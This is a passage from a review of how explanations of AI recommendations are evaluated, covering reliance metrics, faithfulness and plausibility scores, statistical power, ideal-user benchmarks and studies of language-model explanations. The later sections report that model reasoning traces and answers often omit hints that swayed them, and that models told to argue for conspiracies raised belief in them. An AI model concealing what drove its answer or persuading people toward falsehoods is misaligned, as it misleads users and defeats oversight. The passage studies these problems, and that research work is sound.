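Inconsistent vocabulary makes such mismatches hard to see. When Löfström and colleagues compared surveys of evaluation criteria, they had to treat "trust", "calibrated trust", "appropriate trust" and "reliance" as names for one criterion. A reader told that an explanation "improved trust" may not know whether people felt more confident, accepted more recommendations or became better at spotting the wrong ones.

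Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that had measured the last of these. They kept 22 of 729 search results, excluding studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. The 22 are therefore among the field's more careful studies. Even so, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported how often people accepted mistakes without directly reporting how often they rejected good advice. In such a study, people who simply became more suspicious of the AI could appear to have improved.

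The studies also used different definitions of appropriate reliance on AI. Ten scored only the final decision. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out cases where the user's first answer already matched the AI's advice. The remaining two measured the AI's helpful and harmful influence on the user across every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

The same data can produce very different results depending on which decisions a researcher counts. Suppose users judge 100 mistaken recommendations. In 50 cases they initially make the same mistake as the AI and keep that answer. In the other 50 they are right at first, but switch to the AI's wrong answer in 10. A researcher who scores all final decisions will report that users accepted 60% of the mistakes, while one who counts only the cases where users initially disagreed with the AI will report 20%.

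Both figures are useful, since the first shows how many mistakes got through and the second shows how many the AI caused. But because they measure different things, a reader can't conclude from 60% in one paper and 20% in another that the second explanation was better.

Researchers who develop general-purpose methods such as LIME can reasonably leave the purpose unnamed, because they cannot foresee every use. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman thinks they should still name at least one task, or class of tasks, that the method will improve, and say how they expect people to use the explanation. This would take a paragraph and give reviewers something to check the evaluation measure against.

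Simple measures of agreement are still worth recording. If an explanation changes neither how often people agree with the AI nor how often they change their minds, participants may not have read it.

### Computed scores in place of users

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. The examples in the last column apply them to Reiter's medical system.

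| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients, and the experimenter counts the wrong recommendations they catch |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one | Volunteers learn the signs of two invented diseases and predict what the system will diagnose |
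| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None; software computes a score | The researcher counts how many findings each explanation mentions |

Each level of evaluation costs less than the one above it and gives less direct evidence about what a hospital wants to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed scores most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that a type of explanation works. For example, if short lists of rules have already helped doctors, a researcher can reasonably report that a new algorithm produces shorter lists. They also accept computed scores when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

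All this assumes that results at the different levels agree, and they may not. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, even a simplified task with real people failed to predict results on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing the links between levels with a large table of real tasks (rows) and explanation methods (columns), with each cell recording how well the method worked. One source they suggested was a collection of clinical cases in which the system sees the patient's record and the clinician also has current information that the system lacks, as Reiter's doctor does. Every cell would need its own experiment, so the table would be very expensive to fill.

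#### Faithfulness scores

Most faithfulness scores are based on changing a model's input and measuring how much its prediction changes. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying, and the explanation ranks debts as the most important factor, then income, then age. The researcher removes each factor separately. If the prediction moves by 30 percentage points without the debts, 20 without the income and 2 without the age, the ranking is correct. An explanation that put age first would score badly. Other versions remove the factors cumulatively, starting with the highest ranked, and measure how quickly the prediction changes.

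Another check replaces the model's learned values with random ones. An explanation that reflects what the model learned should then change. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others showing that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of software that only traces the edges of objects. Such a heatmap looks convincing because it outlines the animal in the photograph, but it would look much the same whatever the model had learned. Passing the check shows that an explanation depends on the model to some degree, but doesn't prove that it is faithful.

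Removing features can also mislead evaluators, because the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the model's output for a loan application with the income removed may be little evidence of how it handles ordinary applications.

Faithfulness is close to what an engineer needs from an explanation when looking for a fault, but it is much less informative about whether users will catch mistakes. The apartment model's weights were a perfectly faithful explanation of its prices, yet people who saw them corrected the worst prices less than people who did not.

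#### Scores for looking plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Researchers often compute it by comparing the explanation with one that a person supplied. For example, a radiologist and a heatmap might each mark 100 pixels of a scan as important, with 50 pixels marked by both. The usual score is the number of pixels that both marked divided by the number that either marked, which is 50/150, or 33%.

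*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reports, using Nauta and colleagues' data, that 68 of the 181 papers that computed a score used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. It sets out the usual reasons for using plausibility and argues against each.

An explanation of an AI system is supposed to describe how that system decided, but some evaluations score it by how well it matches a person's explanation. If a model recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the snow. People asked to mark the important part of the picture will mark the wolf, so the heatmap that reveals the fault gets a low score.

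A more persuasive reason to score explanations on plausibility is that a model which looks at the same features as an expert is more likely to be right. If so, users could take a plausible explanation as a sign of a good recommendation. But the usual scores don't guarantee this connection, because a plausible explanation scores well even when the recommendation is wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* calls plausible explanations of wrong recommendations misleading.

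Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Method A produces explanations that look plausible for 90% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Method B's explanations look plausible for 85% of the correct recommendations and 20% of the mistaken ones. Averaged over all recommendations, A scores 90% and B scores 72%, so a researcher who judges methods by plausibility will choose A. But a user who rejected every recommendation with an implausible explanation would catch 80% of the mistakes with B and 10% with A.

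The paper proposes rewarding explanations that are more plausible when the decision is better. In this example, that means scoring the difference between 85% and 20%. Like any test of scrutability, this requires knowing which recommendations are wrong. It also relies on people noticing that an explanation looks odd, so a good score would justify an experiment with users but could not replace one.

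### Missing comparisons and small samples

Some experiments have no group that sees the recommendation without an explanation, so they cannot show whether explanations help. Blendle's second experiment, for example, only compared two kinds of explanation with each other. This design is sensible for a company that has already decided to offer explanations, or must do so by law, and only wants to choose between them.

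Even a comparison group that sees only the recommendation may not be enough. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment, which showed people real or random heatmaps over hotel reviews. Real heatmaps raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and random heatmaps raised it by about 7 points (3 to 10).

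Without the random heatmaps as a comparison, a reader would have credited the whole gain to the choice of which words to highlight. Much of the gain may have come from people accepting more advice from an AI that was far better at the task than they were.

Many studies are also too small to measure how well people detect mistakes. If 100 participants each judge 20 recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time, only 200 of the 2,000 judgements concern mistakes.

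Suppose people catch half of the mistakes without an explanation and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The formula used earlier for return rates gives the number of judgements of mistaken recommendations that each group must make:

n = 16 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.1² = 400

This assumes that the judgements are independent, but someone who catches one mistake is more likely to catch the next. If 20% of the variation lies between participants and each participant sees eight mistakes, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Each group then needs 960 judgements of mistakes from 120 participants.

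The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average, but sample sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 274. A study with 309 participants divided into three groups could reliably detect a change of about 11 points or more if each person saw eight mistakes. If each person saw only two, the change would have to be at least about 15 points.

Studies with experts are often much smaller. Suh and colleagues found several papers with only two or three domain experts, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants. If three experts each judge ten mistaken recommendations with an explanation and ten without, the study can reliably detect only changes of about 37 percentage points or more, even if the judgements are independent.

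Three experts can reveal a serious problem in a single session, as the ecology professor did with the leaf classifier, but such a session cannot show that an explanation helps people catch more mistakes. Researchers who can afford only a few experts should have each one judge many mistakes. They should also publish the confidence interval so that readers can see how large an effect the study might have missed.

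Another weakness is testing every participant on the same few AI mistakes, which recruiting more participants does not fix. If everyone judges the same eight mistakes, the experiment shows only how people handle those eight, and one unusual case can change the result. Drawing each participant's cases at random from a larger pool of mistakes reduces this problem and takes no extra work once the pool exists.

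### How much an explanation could have helped

Few studies estimate how many more mistakes people could catch with the information in an explanation. Without that estimate, even the results of a large and careful experiment are hard to judge. If an explanation helps people catch two more mistakes in every hundred recommendations, that is a poor result if it contained enough information to expose ten more, but a very good one if it could have exposed only three.

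Guo and colleagues compare real users with an ideal one. They first specify what the user can do, what might be true, and how good each action would be in each case. In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5 either way.

The ideal user knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome, works out the probabilities from what is in front of them, and takes the action with the highest expected score. If V is the information available, the ideal user's average score is

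R(V) = average over all v of [the highest expected score of any action, given V = v]

With no information about the individual patient, the ideal user has to take the same action every time, and R(∅) is the score of the best such action. The value of the information is the difference:

value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines the value of an AI signal as how much it could reduce loss if people used it optimally. It notes that people may misread a recommendation or give it too much or too little weight. The usefulness of AI assistance depends on the combined value of the AI's signal and the person's own information. A more accurate AI helps a doctor little if it improves only on cases she could already diagnose.

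Using data from real hospital patients, Guo and colleagues estimate that the information about each patient could raise the score in the biopsy example by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without it. Better use of that information could therefore improve decisions noticeably. If the possible gain had been close to zero, even a perfect explanation would have made little difference, and the researchers would not have needed to run an experiment.

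#### Why an ideal user needs no explanation

Highlighted words, feature weights and similar explanations are calculations. Software takes the input x and the recommendation ŷ and computes an explanation z from them. An ideal user who already has x and ŷ learns nothing further from z about the true state s, such as whether the patient has the disease:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The probabilities stay the same, so the best action and its expected score do too. Similarly, you learn nothing new from the total on a bill if you have already added up the items. The recommendation itself also doesn't help an ideal user who has the model's entire input.

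Real people cannot take in everything in an X-ray or a long record. An explanation can point them to a detail they overlooked, or let them compare how the model used the information with how they would have used it. Anyone who offers such an explanation to people who have the full input is therefore assuming that they use it imperfectly. This is a safe assumption, but it means that the explanation can work only by correcting a particular shortcoming, and researchers seldom say which one.

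An explanation can also give the user new information. A doctor who has examined the patient but not read the record learns part of what the record contains from the sentence "the data show no high temperature". Such an explanation has value even for an ideal user, and the evaluator can calculate how much.

#### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A system makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Accepting a mistake does 5 units of harm, and rejecting a correct recommendation does 1. Based on her own observations alone, the doctor doubts 12 of the mistakes and 8 of the correct recommendations. When she combines her observations with the explanation, she doubts 16 of the mistakes and 4 of the correct recommendations.

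| | Mistakes caught (of 20) | Correct recommendations rejected (of 80) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reject everything | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Ideal user with own observations | 12 | 8 | 48 |
| Ideal user with observations and explanation | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Real doctors with observations and explanation | 14 | 10 | 40 |

An ideal user with only the observations misses 8 mistakes, at a loss of 5 each, and rejects 8 correct recommendations, at a loss of 1 each, for a total loss of 48. With the explanation, the user misses 4 mistakes and rejects 4 correct recommendations, for a total of 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24. The explanation could therefore reduce the loss by 24.

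The real doctors reach 40. Nobody can do better than 48 on average with the observations alone, so the doctors must have learned something from the explanation. They could have learned much more, since their improvement of 8 is only a third of the possible 24.

The experiment still needs a group of doctors who do not see the explanation. Suppose they end up at 60 because they do not make the best use of their own observations. The explanation has then saved 20 in practice, of which 12 comes from helping doctors use what they already knew and 8 from what the explanation added.

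*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* also separates two reasons why people fall short of the ideal. Here the real doctors' cost is 40 and the ideal user's is 24, a gap of 16. The doctors rejected 24 recommendations, while the ideal user rejected 20. If the ideal user also had to reject 24, the extra four would come from the remaining 80 recommendations, of which one in 20 is wrong, and the cost would rise to 26.8. Rejecting too many recommendations therefore accounts for only 2.8 of the gap, and rejecting the wrong ones accounts for the other 13.2.

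This resembles the distinction between response bias and discrimination, but it is measured in units of harm. The hospital can conclude from it that advising doctors to be less suspicious would achieve little, and that they need a clearer explanation or training in how to read it.

#### What the benchmark has shown so far

Guo and colleagues applied their method to Bansal and colleagues' reviews. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own judgements reflected, so even an ideal user would have gained little from them. The exception was the highlights for the AI's answer on book reviews, the one task where explanations had helped people when the AI was wrong. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing results before the experiment.

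Explanations could help more with the hotel reviews, because people judged these poorly on their own and the real heatmaps and similar examples contained a moderate amount of information that people lacked. This fits the gains in accuracy, except that random heatmaps, which contain no such information, produced a gain almost as large. The benchmark measures how much people could learn from an explanation, but they may also do better for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content.

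People can leave much of the information in an AI's predictions unused. In one task in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. People who saw the predictions reached about 30%, which was better than deciding alone but less than half of the value the predictions contained.

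Guo and colleagues' other demonstrations illustrate the calculations but are weaker evidence about users, because they don't show what people do with an explanation. In the biopsy example, rules applied to radiology reports stood in for doctors' decisions. In another, on detecting whether a model had learned from toxic comments, a language model stood in for the human judge.

### Objections to an ideal-user standard

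The results depend on how bad each kind of error is, which is often unknown. In the worked example, suppose that accepting a mistake and rejecting a correct recommendation each count as a loss of 1. The ideal user's loss is then 16 without the explanation and 8 with it. The real doctors, who missed 6 mistakes and rejected 10 correct recommendations, also have a loss of 16, so the same decisions now achieve none of the possible gain instead of a third. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for many scoring rules and looking at the worst case, which reflects the uncertainty but may leave the evaluator without a clear answer.

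Researchers cannot observe the ideal user's performance, so they have to estimate this benchmark from data. If every patient's X-ray is unique, a computer can memorise which patient had which disease, and the ideal user will appear to be perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had set aside. But grouping discards detail, and if that detail was important, the benchmark will be too low and real users will seem closer to the ideal than they are.

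The experimenter may also not know what the user knows. A doctor can notice a patient's colour or tone of voice without writing it down. Guo and colleagues use her decisions as a substitute for these private observations. If adding her decisions to the model's input improves the ideal user's score, she must have information that the input lacked. But a yes-or-no decision reflects only part of what she saw. For example, she may have noticed a fever but thought it unimportant until she saw temperature listed in an explanation.

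An ideal user also thinks without effort. A real doctor who spends ten minutes on an explanation has ten minutes less for the next patient, so it may be sensible for her to examine it much less thoroughly than the ideal user would. An evaluator could deduct points for the time she spends. Without that deduction, a long explanation that exposes every mistake will score higher on the benchmark than a short one that exposes nearly all of them.

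A more basic objection is that the score may leave out what people care about. One reader of Hullman's post, making much the same point about liability as Reiter, argued that an explanation might get radiologists to use a tool they would otherwise avoid, even if their decisions were then slightly worse than those of people who followed the AI without an explanation. An experiment that requires everyone to use the system would not measure that benefit.

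Another reader imagined a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the AI rejected an applicant partly because being trans made the applicant's job less secure. If the officer then approves the loan and the score counts only repayments, her decision may lower the score and make the explanation look harmful. She would say she learned something she needed to know. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has described the decision wrongly, but she doubts that this excuses the vaguer papers in the field, since most of them lack a clear goal even for decisions that are easy to score.

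## Explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations in the experiments above came from software that analysed a classifier or a simple statistical model. A language model writes its own explanations, usually without being asked. If someone asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, it will answer and then add several sentences supporting its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this probably comes from training on people's preferences, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed responses.

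A language model's explanation is fluent whether or not its answer is right. A model that missed the fever in Reiter's example could still write a convincing paragraph in favour of Reditis. Because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, whatever caused the wrong diagnosis may reappear in the explanation, stated as a fact. Like the justifications Balog and colleagues describe, the explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

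### Traces, summaries and reasons written afterwards

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its final answer. It can run to thousands of words, with false starts and repeated checks. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of this text. A model can also write reasons after the answer is fixed, and it may not be the model that produced the answer.

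Of the explanations a language model writes, only the reasoning trace comes before the answer, so only the trace can have influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted text into the traces of three models. Before the insertion, over 99% of the models' responses contained a particular element. Afterwards, it appeared in about 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, depending on the inserted text, and in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' responses.

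A trace can influence the answer and still omit other influences on it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answered it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as influential and checked whether the trace acknowledged relying on it.

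The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written hint. Another language model classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The traces acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

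These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different automatic check of the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and others found 39%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The results are better evidence that models differ and all leave things out than of how often they do so in ordinary use.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, of 10,506 similar cases, only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% and only the answer did in 0.5%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list what influenced them.

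Whatever the cause, the omission matters to users. Suppose a patient's record contains a note from a colleague who suspects Reditis, and the model chooses Reditis because of that note. A doctor who knows the colleague was guessing could discount the diagnosis, but only if she learns that it rests on the note. She is more likely to learn this from the trace than from the answer. She would have to read a lot, though, since the median trace in Young's study ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, or very roughly 600 to 2,900 words.

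### Which kind helps people spot wrong answers

Palod and colleagues compared all these kinds of explanation in one experiment. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges.

Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. After reading each answer, participants said whether they thought it was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

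The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, reasons why the answer was correct, or reasons why it might be correct and why it might not. DeepSeek-V3, a different model from the one that had solved the problems, wrote both sets of reasons. For the one-sided version, the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

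| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Said it was helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |

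Palod and colleagues report the percentages but not d′ or c, which are calculated here from the pooled acceptance rates. As before, a higher d′ means people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means they are more willing to accept answers, right or wrong.

As measured by d′, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with any of the four explanations than with the answer alone, and the full trace had the highest d′. This calculation doesn't support the paper's claim that only reasons for and against improved that ability. The paper's figures also show that both summaries and reasons for and against led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone, although the paper says only reasons for and against did.

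Only the two-sided reasons raised d′ about as much as the full trace did and left people as willing to accept answers as they were without an explanation. Traces and one-sided reasons made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Summaries barely changed that willingness, but d′ was lower with them than with two-sided reasons.

The paper's title refers to false trust, which the researchers define as the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. Someone who guessed would score about 50%, because half the answers were wrong. False trust was highest for the answer alone (47.3%), followed by one-sided reasons (43.9%), summaries (43.6%), traces (41.9%) and two-sided reasons (40.9%). The researchers nevertheless report that traces and one-sided reasons significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Only one-sided reasons led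 people to accept more of the wrong answers, and only by about four percentage points.

None of these differences is certain. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points, even if we treat all the judgements as independent. The largest difference from the answer alone is 7.3 points. The margin of error on a difference in d′ is about 0.5, which is larger than any difference in the table. By the earlier sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 190 people per group to detect a drop of 7.3 points reliably.

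The objections in the two-sided explanations were also rather weak, at least in the paper's printed example. There, the AI gives the correct value of an integral, and the objections list possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, without claiming that the AI made any of them. A reader could use such a list to check the working, but every answer came with objections, so their presence alone did not show which answers were wrong.

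### What users called helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached that answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided reasons, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, and least often for the actual traces. Choosing an explanation by this rating would have meant choosing the one with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

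For traces, helpfulness ratings were strongly related to whether people believed the answer. People judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Their judgements were right in 55.8% of cases where they called the trace helpful and 66.7% where they called it unhelpful. The question about helpfulness came last, so some people may have called a trace unhelpful simply because they had already rejected the answer. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning, similarly reports that people who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors.

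Palod and colleagues also asked participants beforehand whether they could solve each problem. People who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 61.5% of the time with reasons for and against it. An unnecessary objection might make someone doubt what they know, but these groups were probably tiny (61.5% could be 8 out of 13). Among people who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was highest with traces (58.9%) and lowest with only the answer (46.7%).

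A trace can also come in different formats, and Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format affects how well people find errors. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for the faulty step. The table gives three of the formats:

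| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

People most often preferred the format with a plan, but they missed over 40% of the errors when using it. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for evaluating reasoning critically, but it produced the most false alarms. People also said they would rely most on the plain steps, and they did in fact perform best with that format.

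The false alarm rates are less certain than they look because each person judged each format only once in this task. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% probably comes from about three extra false alarms. The difference in finding errors is larger, but people who know they are looking for a faulty step in a short solution to a fairly easy problem will find many more errors than people who read an explanation in passing.

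### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues studied people who, unlike the participants in the exam experiment, could look things up. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Each person saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

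| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are again calculated from the acceptance rates. A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a preliminary test, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

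Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, as the lower values of c show. The small change in d′ could easily be chance. By contrast, people who saw sources accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit for those answers.

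An evaluator who relied on ratings would have missed all this. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, people rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions. After a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question when the answer had no explanation, compared with 27.6% when it had one.

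The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, and even they accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers had also checked that the sources were real and relevant, which users of an ordinary chatbot cannot assume.

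Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on only three questions, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference.

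An earlier, much smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked factual claims using either explanations from a language model or passages from a search engine. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong, and the researchers concluded that reading an explanation may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages.

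Sources fit Fok and Weld's account because they make an answer easier to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make a similar point in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews studies relevant to the assistants that companies, hospitals and employers offer. They suggest that sources reduce the effort of checking, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

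One review distinguishes whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Almost all the studies measured what people did with the answer, and few measured suspicion directly. So when people accept a wrong answer, an evaluator often can't tell whether they never doubted it or doubted it but failed to find the error. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a warning might help people who had no doubts, but people who had doubts need a way to check the answer.

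### Warnings and other changes to the advice

General warnings that the AI makes mistakes are easy to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in Blanchard and colleagues' review. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better in another study, which covered three tasks.

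Warnings also give organisations only limited legal protection. The review cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to a language model's advice, including a warning. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each initial answer, they saw advice and an explanation from GPT-4o and could change their answers.

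One group saw the advice unaltered. Another saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on the words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

On the law questions, highlights and implied answers made people better at resisting wrong advice, but people also tended to reject more correct advice. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the researchers' overall score, the rate of switching to correct advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. On the jars, none of the changes improved that score.

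This score can also rise just because people become more sceptical. Suppose they follow 69% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice, a ratio of about 2.2. If they become stricter and follow 50% and 16%, the ratio rises to about 3.1, although d′ is still 1. On the law questions, the reminder did better than just making people stricter, because those who saw it followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice.

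This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the discouraging results for warnings elsewhere. The reminder appeared at most four times, in a session that typically lasted less than ten minutes. There were also only two law questions. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a reminder that appears on every answer.

### Critiques from a second model

A designer can ask a second model to look for errors in an answer instead of asking the first model to defend it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to point out problems in code that a language model had written, then compared these critics with contractors paid to review the code.

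The critics caught more bugs than the contractors. On code with naturally occurring errors, people also preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critics reported some bugs that did not exist, and the researchers warn that these false reports could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

Contractors who worked with a critic caught more bugs than they did on their own. They caught about as many as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms rather than finding more bugs. This is better evidence that a model's text helps people detect mistakes than any of the experiments with one-sided explanations, although it comes from paid code reviewers rather than ordinary users.

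A critic can report that it found no problem, so a user can learn something from whether it objects as well as from what it writes. By contrast, the model that wrote reasons for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment had to object to every answer, right or wrong.

How useful an objection is depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

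| | 20% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | 160 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 67% | 30% |

The critic is equally good in both columns. But when only 5% of answers are wrong, most of its objections are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore them. The critic can still save work, because checking 135 flagged answers takes much less time than checking all 1,000. An evaluation should report errors caught, false alarms, and how many of the answers were wrong.

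### Stronger models

Kim and colleagues collected most of their material from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, and Bo and colleagues also used GPT-4o. Models have improved much since then, so some of these results may no longer apply. For example, Kim and colleagues found that self-contradiction in an explanation was one of the few warning signs that helped users. Users lose that sign if a better model's wrong explanations are consistent.

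The benefit of sources is more likely to last, because it comes from evidence outside the model. It still depends on users opening the links, and they have less reason to do so when the model is usually right. In the main experiments above, about half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a strong model would get wrong on the same questions.

One-sided explanations will probably remain a problem. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Across several leading models, the models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model argued for the conspiracy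 also reported more trust in AI. An ordinary assistant is not instructed to mislead, but the result suggests that a capable model can make a wrong answer persuasive.

Faithfulness may improve, but larger models will not necessarily be more faithful. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often its traces acknowledged the hints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1 (89.9% against 74.8%), although both have the same number of active parameters, so differences in training seem to matter more.

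Better models will also fail in ways that people do not expect, since they sometimes get easy tasks wrong and hard ones right. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to this. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, making one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid to use the tool on a task that would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

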